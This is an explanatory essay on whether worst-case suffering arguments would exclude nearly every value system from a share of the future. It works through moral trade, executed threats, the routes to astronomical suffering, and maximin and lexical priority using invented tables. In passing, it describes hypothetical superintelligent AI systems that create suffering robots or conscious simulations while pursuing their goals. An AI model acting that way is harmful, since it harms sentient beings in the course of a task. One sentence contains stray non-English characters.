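# Worst-case suffering arguments that would exclude nearly every value system from the future

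## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Worst-case suffering arguments belong to ethics and to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. They concern the long-term future, which may hold far more resources than people use today and far more beings able to suffer. Whoever controls those resources could cause suffering on an enormous scale, by accident or on purpose. If preventing that matters more than anything else, or nearly so, it seems prudent to keep vast resources away from people whose values carry a risk of it. But almost all values carry some risk, so anyone who applies this reasoning consistently has to exclude nearly everyone from the future, including themselves.

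A *value system* is a set of goals and moral views that would guide how its holders use the resources they control. A *share* is the portion of future resources that those holders may use. *Exclusion* means denying them any share, whereas limiting what they may do with a share is a much milder step. *Astronomical suffering* is suffering far greater in total than all that has existed on Earth, and the risk of it is often called *s-risk*, short for suffering risk.

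Definitions of an s-risk vary a little. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches the subject, measures the suffering against what one should expect in the future, not against the Earth's past. One example is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. The happy would outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one, and the event would still count as an s-risk. A future can therefore contain the kind of disaster the argument depends on even if it goes well for almost everyone.

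### The argument in four steps

1. Any value system whose holders command vast resources has some chance above zero of causing astronomical suffering.
2. A decision-maker should judge each option by its worst possible outcome, or else weight suffering very heavily.
3. Refusing a share is safe.
4. So the decision-maker should refuse a share to nearly every value system, including the decision-maker's own.

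Step 1 is a weak assumption, because any chance above zero is enough. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* treats the worst s-risks as much less likely than human extinction, and someone could agree with that and still accept step 1. Few people would claim that their values, backed by the resources of a galaxy, could never lead to disaster through cruelty, conflict or error. One such error is a *near miss*, in which an attempt to realise certain values goes slightly wrong and turns out worse than no attempt.

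The four steps combine ideas from work on suffering risks (s-risks), decision theory and moral compromise, and no single published work seems to set them out together. The people who worry most about s-risks do not draw the argument's conclusion. In one essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk calls for making s-risks a priority and urges everyone who shares that concern to compromise with those who want humanity to have a cosmic future.

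The most similar argument may be in "An Even Deeper Atheism", an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith discusses the fragility of value, the idea that an extreme pursuit of slightly wrong goals tends to end in a worthless future. In *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, lukstafi reads the essay as pushing this idea towards a reductio, a conclusion odd enough to cast doubt on the premises. If small differences in values are fatal, then the differences between humans are a worry too, not only those between humans and machines. The structure resembles that of worst-case suffering arguments, but a worthless future is a milder outcome than one full of suffering, which is worse than nothing and can make an empty future look attractive by comparison.

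### Why share the future with rivals at all?

Dividing the future is a serious proposal, and it raises the question of who should get a share. The reasoning behind the proposal starts with arrangements between friends.

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes two people, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering in the meat industry. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight global poverty and does not think animals matter morally. Each wishes the other would do a bit more, so Paul gives up meat in return for Victoria giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Victoria would not have given that much for the poor alone, but she and Paul both now think the world is better. Ord calls this *moral trade*, which he defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

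Even opponents can gain by cooperating. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, so their gifts would roughly cancel out. If they instead give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like, neither side is worse off on guns and both get something they value.

Ord warns that moral trade makes things better according to the people who trade, but not necessarily according to anyone else. Two parties could strike a bargain that a third finds appalling. Ord thinks such harms would be very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views took part. That may well be right for charity donations, where the stakes of any one bargain are modest. It is less reassuring when each party gets a galaxy and the beings who might suffer there have no say in the bargain.

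Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, had already applied the same idea to the cosmos. In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists want to preserve natural ecosystems with all the suffering they contain, while animal welfarists would remove most wild habitats to reduce that suffering. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will impose its values on everything within reach. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, and values winning at 100 and losing at 0.

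One way to compare a gamble like this with a sure thing is to calculate its *expected value*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For each side, that is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Now suppose the welfarists offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects, and to keep some copies of everything. If both sides find this about 60% as good as total victory, each gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

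Not everyone gains from such deals. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. For that person, a 50% chance of getting all the reachable matter, M, is worth M²/2 in expectation, while a guaranteed half is worth only (M/2)², or M²/4, so they would rather fight than split it. Tomasik suspects such agents are rare. Everyone else could divide resources most easily before anyone launches the first self-replicating probes, because checking that a bargain is being kept across intergalactic distances would be nearly impossible.

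Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, is part of a series called *Better Futures*. An earlier essay in the series argues that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to agree on that range and aim for it. They think trade among people who disagree is the most likely way to get there, given the right conditions. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisable human society and a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get something close to its ideal. The gains from trade shrink when both sides want as many resources as they can get and want to use them in very particular ways, because then neither can give up much without losing a lot of what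 it values.

The essay *Stratified Utopia* describes a future in which the cosmos is divided into shells around the Earth, with everyday human values in the inner shells and stranger ones further out. It gives something like this about a 5% chance. This compromise is attractive because everyday values can be 99% satisfied with about 1% of the cosmos.

Forethought's later piece *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that the gains from trade grow with the number of people who share power. On this view, apart from any unfairness to the people left out, a decision-maker who excludes four parties in five also rules out the bargains those parties could have made.

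But vast resources also make vast threats possible, which is the basis of the argument against sharing them. In an *executed threat*, someone threatens to do what another party most abhors and then does it. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over resources. If bad things weigh more than good ones, executed threats that use only a small fraction of all resources could destroy most of the value of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. They do not conclude that most people should get nothing. That conclusion requires a particular view about how much the worst outcomes count.

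### What counts as judging by the worst case

Step 2 covers several different rules, and a good part of the dispute is about which of them anyone should accept.

The strictest is *maximin*. Under this rule a decision-maker picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad and ignores probabilities altogether. A disaster with a chance of one in a trillion weighs exactly as much as one with a chance of one in two. (The word has a second use, which the website Socrethics explains: in population ethics, maximin ranks whole populations by the welfare of their worst-off member. The rule in step 2 ranks options by their worst outcome.)

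A less extreme approach keeps expected value but counts suffering for more. It multiplies each unit of suffering by a *suffering weight*, w, before comparing it with units of good. Suffering and good count equally when w = 1, while w = 1,000 means it takes a thousand units of good to make up for one of suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a similar notion, the "normative exchange rate", which is how much happiness can counterbalance a given amount of suffering according to one's values.

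*Lexical priority* means that no amount of other good can make up for any increase in the prioritised bad. It is easy to confuse with maximin, but unlike maximin, it takes into account how likely a disaster is. Someone who gives suffering lexical priority would not accept any amount of other good in return for making a disaster more likely.

A *suffering-focused view* is a moral view that gives special or overriding importance to preventing suffering. DiGiovanni describes two kinds. Some give suffering heavy weight, so an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also brings a much greater amount of good. Others give preventing suffering lexical priority, so no amount of good is enough, at least for some forms of suffering.

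To motivate this view, Vinding (2020) asks the reader in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* to imagine walking past a house where someone is being tortured and could be helped at no personal risk. Walking on to pursue some other aim would seem as wrong as anything could be, and Vinding asks whether it should matter who the sufferer is or how near the house is. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding considers suffering so unbearable that the person undergoing it judges that no amount of happiness could outweigh it. If that judgement deserves to be taken at face value, any finite weight on such suffering looks too small, and lexical priority begins to look right.

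These cases support giving suffering heavy weight, and perhaps something stronger, but they support maximin much less. The person in the house is certainly suffering, and the passer-by would give up almost nothing by helping. In step 2, the suffering may be extremely unlikely, and avoiding it means giving up everything good that a share could have produced. Someone can fully accept the judgment about the house and still think that a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering should count for less than certain suffering.

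Research on s-risks does not depend on maximin either. DiGiovanni gives the usual case for it, which is that avoiding the worst *plausible* outcomes is the most effective way to reduce *expected* suffering. What is plausible and what is expected both depend on probability. Some people would go further and set a *probability threshold*, a level of probability below which they disregard a possible outcome. The worst-case argument has no threshold, so a minute chance satisfies step 1 as well as a large one.

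Step 3 may be the most doubtful step, though it looks harmless. In Ord's account of moral trade, a deal must be better for both parties than the default, which is whatever would happen without a deal. In Tomasik's example the default is a fight for total control. Step 3 instead assumes a much more comfortable default, in which the disappointed party goes away, nobody else moves in, and the resources lie idle. This is an *empty future*, meaning that those resources support no sentient life. Refusal is a safe choice if it leads to an empty future, but if it leads to a war over the refused share, the decision-maker has two bad worst cases to compare.

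### Five shares and an arbiter

A numerical example shows what each rule would require. An imagined decision-maker, the *arbiter*, can grant or refuse each of five value systems an equal share of the future. The arbiter decides on each share separately, and a refused share stays unused.

A share counts +1 if its holders use it as they wish, −1 if it ends in astronomical suffering, and 0 if it goes unused. The chances of disaster are as follows.

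| Value system | What its holders want | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Retributive order | A society in which wrongdoers suffer as they deserve | 1 in 10 |
| Common-sense humanism | Long, free and prosperous human lives | 1 in 1,000 |
| Classical utilitarianism | The greatest possible surplus of happiness over suffering | 1 in 10,000 |
| Collectors of inanimate art | Galaxies of sculpture, with nobody living in them | 1 in 100,000 |
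| Suffering-focused view | As little suffering as possible | 1 in 1,000,000 |

All of these numbers are invented for illustration. Nobody has measured the chance that utilitarians would ruin a galaxy, and a reader who thinks humanists are safer than utilitarians can swap the two rows. The important points are that the chances differ by a factor of 100,000 from top to bottom and that none of them is zero.

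The scoring also simplifies by treating each share as either going as its holders wish or ending in disaster. A real share could contain a great deal of both happiness and suffering, as in the case of the 10²⁵ unhappy beings. The −1 is the same size as the +1 so that any extra concern for suffering has to come from the arbiter's rule.

The most generous assumption is that success counts +1 whoever achieves it. The arbiter gives the sculpture collectors as much credit as the humanists, though a real judge might give them none. A reader commenting on *Stratified Utopia* raises a harder version of the problem, which is that some people consider other people's utopias worse than nothing. Someone who sees the natural world as mostly suffering has little to offer someone who thinks life under complete management by AI would be a kind of torture. The example leaves out such conflicts, which makes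 the case for sharing as strong as it could be. If the arbiter still refuses to grant shares, the risk of disaster must be the reason.

Tomasik expects any real division of galaxies to follow power, with each side getting roughly the share that its chances of winning a fight would justify. The arbiter is a hypothetical figure, used to ask what someone free of those pressures ought to decide. But the arbiter has values, which are one of the five value systems in the table.

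## How could almost any value system produce astronomical suffering?

Retributive order is the only one of the five value systems in the table that counts anyone's suffering as a success. A galaxy full of misery would horrify humanists and utilitarians, and it wouldn't serve the art collectors' aims. Yet Step 1 of the argument is that any of the five might produce such a galaxy, so the argument requires some way for fairly ordinary aims to lead to disaster.

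Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe several ways this could happen. They focus on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because such a system might end up with sole control of vast resources. But many of their scenarios need only advanced technology and people who own a lot of it.

They distinguish three kinds of outcome. An astronomical suffering outcome can occur even if only a fraction of the population suffers. In a net suffering outcome, lives that are mostly unhappy outnumber lives that are mostly happy at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives are the majority among everyone who will ever live.

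Step 1 requires only astronomical suffering, which a large enough population could contain even if only a tiny fraction of its minds suffered. Sotala and Gloor cite one estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them lived in torment, that would be 10¹⁶ tormented minds, over a million times the number of people alive today.

### Suffering that somebody wants

Active sadism seems fairly rare now, but Roman crowds watched forced fights between gladiators, some of them convicted criminals, and many people still want criminals to suffer badly. Death currently limits how much anyone can make another person suffer. Sotala and Gloor imagine societies that keep prisoners alive indefinitely to torture them, and slaves whose owners heal them after every injury. A retributive society could inflict such suffering deliberately if its members believed that some crimes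 deserve endless punishment and had the technology to deliver it.

More tolerant value systems can also allow astronomical suffering. In one of Sotala and Gloor's scenarios, the creators of the first superintelligence instruct it to give every living human a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think this would practically guarantee that some owners would use their territory for widespread cruelty. If one person in a million did so, eight billion owners would produce 8,000 such territories. Humanists who value freedom might well agree to this arrangement, and the danger would come more from the lack of rules than from what they want.

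### Suffering as a by-product

Factory farming is the obvious precedent. People crowded animals together because it was an efficient way to produce cheap meat, not because they wanted to hurt them. Forethought notes that factory farms did not exist in 1900 and by 2025 were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year.

Digital workers could be a much larger source of suffering. Pain is useful to animals because it steers their behaviour, and evolution's reliance on it suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. Developers of robots or software agents might therefore give them something like pain if that were the cheapest way to make them work well. Researchers call the resulting programs *suffering subroutines*.

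Sotala and Gloor add a reason to expect more misery than joy among these minds. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions encourage open-ended play and build an individual's resources. An owner who wants obedient specialists would have more use for fear than for play. This is speculative because the theory concerns humans, and nobody knows whether it applies to designed minds.

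The owner could care only about humans, or about no minds at all. Classical utilitarians care about every mind, but they could reach the same result by calculation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. At that rate, spending a year designing painless robots would lose about 3 × 10²¹ potential lives. Sotala and Gloor point out that a utilitarian superintelligence that took the estimate literally might send out suffering robots straight away, which would be the right choice by its own standards.

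Even a civilization that wanted only to fill galaxies with sculpture could cause astronomical suffering. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) considers an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If it is generally intelligent, it will still want to do science, which might include experiments on sentient creatures, and it will need many capable robots to run its mines and factories. The sculptors would need such robots too, and the robots might suffer even if the finished sculptures contained no living thing.

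Simulations are another possible by-product. An AI might simulate human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, put them through various situations to study their psychology, and then delete them. Tomasik suggests that scientists might rerun evolution on vast numbers of imaginary planets, with all the early and painful deaths that evolution involves. Sotala and Gloor discuss games, in which a player today may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If a future game gave those opponents feelings, the opponents could far outnumber the players.

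People might also spread wild animals to other planets, by making those planets habitable or by sending out capsules of simple life. Tomasik regards this as a serious harm, because most wild animals die painful deaths soon after birth. This case is awkward for humanists, because many of them love nature and would see a second living planet as a triumph. But Tomasik thinks it may not matter much, since making a planet habitable would probably take thousands of years and digital intelligence should arrive well before then.

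Several of these scenarios assume that computers can suffer. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle, and a 65% chance that someone will create them by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take the idea seriously. If computers can't suffer, these scenarios fail, but the ones involving animals are unaffected.

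### Values that go wrong in execution or change over time

Sotala and Gloor use the term *flawed realization* for a future in which an AI gets human values mostly right, but one flaw drastically changes the result. Their example is Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams, which they thought were more important to prevent than the pain. An AI that learned its values from the historical record could adopt a similar priority and enforce it permanently. In the extreme form of a near miss, an error could turn a goal into its opposite.

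Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, argue that technically aligning powerful systems with today's values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment", because those values do not give enough priority to preventing suffering. Their scenarios include AI systems that expand factory farming, create more lives containing severe and chronic suffering, or lock in present attitudes so firmly that later generations cannot improve on them. They give no probability for any of these scenarios in their summary of the paper.

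There is some evidence that the blind spot exists. In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, Stewart reports an analysis, done with Ronen Bar, of intergovernmental AI frameworks. The frameworks systematically left out animals' interests, and the few that mentioned animals mostly treated them as resources for people or as parts of an ecosystem. But policy documents are weak evidence of how an AI system would treat animals, and the drafters may have had other problems in mind.

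Such gaps might last, even though people have corrected some terrible moral errors, including slavery, and a long future allows plenty of time to correct more. Forethought argues that a lot of past progress came about because the victims protested, went on strike and organised. Chickens cannot do that, and designers could create digital minds that never complain about their servitude, so the same process might not correct these errors.

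Values can also get worse over time. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. They argue that present agreement is therefore weak evidence about the distant future, especially once people can redesign their own minds. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, add that the values of digital minds could drift especially fast, because these minds would lack the shared biology that keeps human cultures somewhat alike.

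Competition could push the drift in a bad direction. Bostrom imagines an economy in which most minds are digital copies of human brains that work without a break. If anxious minds were more productive, employers who preferred happy workers would lose out to those who did not. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor observe that his argument relies on productivity and wellbeing happening to coincide. An arbiter who grants the humanists a share is therefore in effect granting it to their successors, whatever they have become after a few million years of such competition.

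### Threats that somebody carries out

In Forethought's example of Alice and Bob, Alice threatens to deliberately mistreat animals because Bob would hate it, but she has no wish to hurt them. If she has committed herself to the threat and he refuses to pay, the animals suffer even though neither of them wanted that.

Even compassionate values could lead to astronomical suffering. People with a suffering-focused view might never threaten anyone, but others have a reason to threaten them by saying they will cause suffering, because they care so much about it.

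A simple calculation shows why a small number of executed threats could do so much damage. Suppose a fraction *f* of all resources goes into executed threats, and the rest into good things. Each unit of resources produces 1 unit of value if someone spends it on good things, and *k* units of harm if someone spends it on carrying out a threat. The value of the future is then

(1 − *f*) − *kf*,

which falls to zero when *f* = 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 1, threats have to consume half of all resources to cancel out everything good. If *k* is 99, they need only 1%.

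The value of *k* might be large because a unit of suffering may count morally for more than a unit of good, or because suffering may take fewer resources to produce. If suffering counts ten times as much and takes a tenth of the resources, then *k* = 100, and threats that use just under 1% of resources cancel out the value of the whole future.

The calculation assumes that value keeps growing in proportion to resources. Some moral views put a ceiling on value, and the result then depends heavily on how they combine good and bad. Suppose the ceiling is 100 units, and the future contains 1,000 units of good and 150 of bad. A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling gets 850, which is still above 100, so the future gets the full score and the threats don't lower it. A view that counts good and bad separately caps the good at 100 and then subtracts 150, for a score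 of −50.

Forethought assumes that executed threats use a small but meaningful fraction of resources. It then asks, for each view, whether the future would be mostly great, meaning that it achieves most of the value it could have.

| Is there a ceiling on value? | How does the view treat bad things? | Forethought's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Subtracts them before applying the ceiling, without heavy weight | A mostly great future seems likely |
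| Yes | Subtracts them before applying the ceiling, with heavy weight | A mostly great future seems unlikely |
| Yes | Counts them separately, with a limit at least as large as the ceiling | Zero net value at best |
| Yes | Counts them separately, with no limit or a much larger one | Probably worse than nothing |
| No | Gives them no heavy weight | Uncertain, and unlikely if the view cannot easily use the same resources as its rivals |
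| No | Gives them heavy weight | A mostly great future is unlikely |

Only one kind of view in the table fares well. But all of these assessments are conditional, and Moorhouse and MacAskill do not estimate how likely executed threats are. They say they have not studied the subject in depth and that very little has been published on it, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

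A threat also requires two parties, so the chance of one depends on the mixture of value systems in the future and how they get along. The arbiter therefore cannot determine that chance from any single row in the table of shares. It might even be zero for a value system that had the whole future to itself.

### How strong is the premise?

"Some chance above zero" can mean several things. It may mean only that the disaster is logically possible. In that sense step 1 is true of every value system, but extremely good outcomes are possible in the same sense. For example, the art collectors might accidentally create the happiest civilisation in history.

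Naming a mechanism is more demanding because it requires describing how the disaster would come about, preferably in steps that resemble past events. Most of the routes above partly meet this standard, since cruel punishment, farming for profit, moral blind spots and coercion all have long histories. The digital cases also depend on an unconfirmed assumption about consciousness.

An arbiter who uses expected value needs an estimated probability, which is still harder to provide. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* tries to provide part of the basis for one by examining how s-risks could arise. It uses Tobias Baumann's division of s-risks into agential ones, where someone inflicts suffering on purpose, incidental ones, where suffering is a by-product, and natural ones, where no agent is involved. Their respective historical counterparts are tyranny, factory farming and disease.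 The essay also argues that the routes to disaster are largely independent, so the chance of at least one disaster is well above the chance of any particular one.

Ten independent routes with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each do give a combined chance of about 1 in 100, but the routes are probably not fully independent. Indifference to digital minds would explain the mistreated workers, the cruel simulations and the violent games, so a civilisation that overcame it would prevent all three. The essay admits that nobody can calculate a precise probability, and claims only that the chance is too high to ignore.

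Tomasik estimates a chance of about 70% that humans or their descendants will cause more suffering than they prevent if they colonise space. Life on planets uses only a tiny fraction of the energy that stars give off, and a civilisation that captured more of it could run vastly more minds. Unless suffering among those minds were extremely rare, total suffering would increase. The estimate leaves out happiness, so a magnificent civilisation with a small miserable minority could easily count against colonisation. It also leaves out any compromises that people with different values might reach.

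Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as human extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala says some people at the Foundational Research Institute, where he and Gloor worked, thought extreme suffering might be even more likely than extinction, though this depended on many assumptions. DiGiovanni's more reassuring comparison with extinction covers only the worst s-risks, a small part of the category, so the two views may be closer than they seem.

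These figures concern humanity, AI, or the future in general, not particular value systems. Someone who accepted Tomasik's 70% would still not know whether utilitarians are more dangerous than humanists, which is what the arbiter has to decide.

### Does it help that almost nobody aims at suffering?

The main argument for optimism is that people try to make things go well and hardly anyone tries to make them go badly. Bostrom once argued that a civilisation able to colonise space on a massive scale could probably also make its members' lives worth living.

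Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare the preferences of future agents with those we would hold after careful reflection. The two may be parallel (future agents want what we would want), orthogonal (they care about things that leave us indifferent), or anti-parallel (they value exactly what we would hate). Exact opposition looks very unlikely because there are so many possible preferences. If future values drift away from ours, they will probably become irrelevant to ours before they become hostile.

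The argument is stronger still because a mind designed for bliss should produce far more happiness per unit of resources than a mind designed for work produces suffering as a side effect. Suppose it produces 1,000 times as much, and future agents use 1% of their resources for blissful minds and 99% for mildly miserable workers. The happiness then comes to 10 units and the suffering to about 1, so a small share of resources used benevolently could outweigh the suffering caused by indifferent use of the rest.

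Brauner and Grosse-Holz largely accept that suffering can occur without anyone aiming at it. They say that indifference towards powerless beings could have devastating side effects, and that some of the most discussed s-risks are of this kind. They also point out that nobody knows how good or bad life would be for a digital mind that no one had tried to make happy. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey disagreed about whether digital minds will have good lives overall, though they leaned slightly towards yes.

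Efficiency could also either reduce suffering or increase it. In an essay that Sotala and Gloor discuss, West describes people as "not evil, just lazy" and expects factory farming to end if growing meat from cells becomes cheaper. West grants that the same laziness might fill game worlds with suffering characters. People might also have the means to make lives good and not use them. Sotala and Gloor mention that 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food went to waste.

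I would not call this a draw, because the two sides are mostly answering different questions.

The case for optimism is a serious argument about the balance of happiness and suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that colonising space has negative expected value only on views that put relatively strong weight on avoiding bad things. But Step 1 is about whether astronomical suffering happens at all. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, 10²⁵ unhappy beings live among a far larger happy population, so the balance is very good but the suffering is still astronomical.

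The optimists do weaken the idea that the danger comes from bad goals. Only the desire for suffering depends mainly on what a value system's holders want. By-products depend on which minds the holders notice and what alternatives they have, drift can affect anyone, and threats depend on the neighbours. So, as step 1 claims, it is hard to find a value system with no risk at all, but this also means that the real differences between value systems may be much smaller than the factor of 100,000 in the arbiter's table.

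## What do maximin and absolute priority for suffering recommend?

Under maximin it does not matter how large those differences are, because the rule ignores probabilities.

Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2005), in *Characterizing Cautious Choice*, define maximin for any decision problem with a set of actions, a set of states and a payoff for each combination of the two. A state is one complete way in which everything outside the decision-maker's control might turn out. If u(a, s) is the value of taking action a in state s, then the worst outcome of a is the lowest value that u(a, s) takes in any state. The rule is to

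choose the action a that maximises minₛ u(a, s).

The arbiter's actions are ways of granting or refusing shares. Each state specifies which of the five value systems would lead to disaster if its holders received a share.

### Three versions of the arbiter's choice

Suppose the arbiter must give its one share to exactly one of the five value systems. Each fails in at least one state, so each has a worst outcome of −1, and all five tie. Maximin gives the arbiter no reason to prefer the suffering-focused view, with its 1 in 1,000,000 chance of disaster, to retributive order, with its 1 in 10. Expected value would favor the suffering-focused view, at 0.999998 against 0.8.

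Now suppose the arbiter may also leave shares unused, and an unused share is certain to be worth 0. The worst outcome of granting a share is −1 and the worst outcome of refusing it is 0, so the arbiter refuses all five applicants. The humanists would still get nothing even if their success were worth a million instead of 1, or if their chance of disaster fell to one in a trillion. Mosquera and colleagues point out that maximin uses only the order of the payoffs, so it also makes no difference whether a disaster counts as −1 or −1,000. People who accept maximin therefore don't need to agree on how bad suffering is compared with how good happiness is.

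The last version removes the guarantee. If the arbiter refuses a share, somebody else might take it later and cause the disaster the arbiter wanted to avoid. Refusing then also has a worst outcome of −1, so every option ties again.

| The arbiter's situation | Worst outcome of granting | Worst outcome of refusing | What maximin recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose exactly one value system | −1 for each | Not allowed | Nothing, because all five tie |
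| Unused shares are certain to stay at 0 | −1 | 0 | Refuse all five |
| Someone else might take an unused share | −1 | −1 | Nothing, because every option ties |

So maximin excludes everyone only if there is a perfectly safe alternative. Whether unused resources would be safe is a factual question, but under maximin a very small doubt is enough to change the answer. Anyone who condemns the humanists because their chance of disaster is above zero has to apply the same standard to the empty galaxy. Probably no one can show that the chance of somebody eventually settling it is exactly zero.

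The ties also depend on counting every disaster as −1. Suppose the worst case for the suffering-focused view is slightly worse, at −1.01, because its enemies would design their threats to hurt its holders as much as possible. An arbiter choosing one value system would then rank it last, below retributive order. A 1% difference in the size of the worst disaster would override a 100,000-fold difference in the probability of disaster.

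Maximin also gives no weight to most precautions. Suppose the humanists offer to install a free safeguard that would prevent every possible disaster but one. Their share would then do at least as well in every state and better in some, which most people would call an improvement. But the worst outcome would still be −1, so a maximin arbiter would be indifferent to the offer. This is strange for a rule whose main attraction is its caution. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson calls the general idea that such changes are improvements the strong principle of statewise dominance, and notes in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (2022) that maximin violates it.

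### When there is no worst case

Maximin compares options by their worst cases, but an option might not have a worst case. However many minds are tormented in a disaster, it seems possible to imagine one more, or another year of torment.

Suppose there is a possible state for every whole number *n*. In state *n*, a disaster would torment *n* minds under the humanists and 2*n* under retributive order. Retributive order is then twice as bad in every state. But because there is no largest *n*, neither value system has a worst outcome for the arbiter to compare.

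Mosquera and colleagues show that the problem remains when payoffs have a floor that they approach but never reach. In their example, the actions and states are whole numbers, and the payoff is arctan(*a* − *s*), which always lies between −π/2 and π/2. For every action *a*, the payoff approaches −π/2 as the state *s* increases, so all actions have the same floor. If the arbiter compares floors instead of worst outcomes, every action counts as a maximin choice, even though each does worse than the next in every state.

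In some cases, there is also no best action. For example, the arbiter might face an endless series of options with guaranteed payoffs of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, perhaps because each adds one more guard to the same vault. Each option is worse than the next, so none satisfies the rule.

A share contains a limited amount of matter and energy, which presumably limits how much suffering anyone could create with it. This may solve the problem, but only if the arbiter is certain of the limit. Under maximin, the arbiter would have to give full weight to any chance that current physics is wrong and the true limit is higher.

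### Breaking ties with the next-worst state

The usual way to break ties under maximin is *leximin*, or lexicographic maximin. Gray's *Rules for Choice Under Ignorance* defines it as comparing the worst outcomes of two options, then the second-worst if those are equal, then the third-worst, and so on until two differ. Under leximin, the humanists' safeguard does count in their favor, because it leaves them with fewer states that end in disaster.

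However, the result depends on how many states the arbiter distinguishes. A simple example has two of the value systems and three states, leaving out the possibility that both systems would fail.

| State | Retributive order | Common-sense humanism |
|---|---|---|
| Both would go well | +1 | +1 |
| Only retributive order would fail | −1 | +1 |
| Only humanism would fail | +1 | −1 |

Each value system has one outcome of −1 and two of +1, so they tie. Suppose the arbiter's assistant notices that humanism could fail either through war or through a slow change in its holders' values, and splits the bottom row in two. Humanism then has two outcomes of −1 and retributive order still has one. The second-worst outcome is −1 for humanism and +1 for retributive order, so leximin favours retributive order. If the assistant had split the middle row instead, leximin would have favoured humanism, even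 though either split changes only the level of detail in the table and not the societies themselves.

Maximin avoids this problem, since copying a row never changes the lowest number in a column. But Gustafsson proves that any rule for choosing without probabilities must give up something that looks reasonable. Suppose一个 option (2, 1) is worth 2 in one state and 1 in another. If neither state is more probable, (2, 1) and (1, 2) should rank equally. Splitting the second state turns them into (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), which should still rank equally if splitting makes no difference. A third option, (2, 2, 1), ranks equally with (1, 2, 2) because they differ only in where the 1 falls. So (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) rank equally. But (2, 2, 1) is at least as good in every state and better in one, so it ought to rank higher.

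The proof also assumes that rankings are transitive and that adding an option does not change how the others compare, and someone could reject either assumption instead. Maximin satisfies both and implies the equal ranking, so the humanists' safeguard does not affect its ranking, whereas under leximin splitting can make a difference.

Gustafsson's proof is about decisions under ignorance, in which the decision-maker has no probabilities. Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* likewise studies leximin as a rule for complete ignorance. The arbiter knows more than that. Estimates of the chances of disaster would be poor, but someone who thinks a cruel society is more dangerous than a kind one is not completely ignorant. The economist John Harsanyi's best-known objection to maximin was that it makes people ignore such knowledge.

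### Forbidding every risk or reducing the total risk

Lexical priority lets the arbiter use those estimates, although one form of it makes no use of them.

That form is a *veto*, which forbids any option with some chance of astronomical suffering. It gives much the same results as maximin. If unused shares are perfectly safe, the arbiter must refuse all five value systems. If they are not, the veto forbids both granting and refusing, so the arbiter has no permissible option.

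The other form requires the arbiter to minimize the probability of astronomical suffering and to consider other goods only to break exact ties. If unused shares carry no risk, this too excludes everyone, since even a 1 in 1,000,000 risk is more than zero. But if an unused share has a 20 in 1,000,000 chance of ending in disaster, leaving it unused is riskier than giving it to a value system with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

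| Option | Chances of disaster in a million | Does granting the share reduce the risk? |
|---|---:|---|
| Retributive order | 100,000 | No |
| Common-sense humanism | 1,000 | No |
| Classical utilitarianism | 100 | No |
| Leaving the share unused | 20 | – |
| Collectors of inanimate art | 10 | Yes |
| Suffering-focused view | 1 | Yes |

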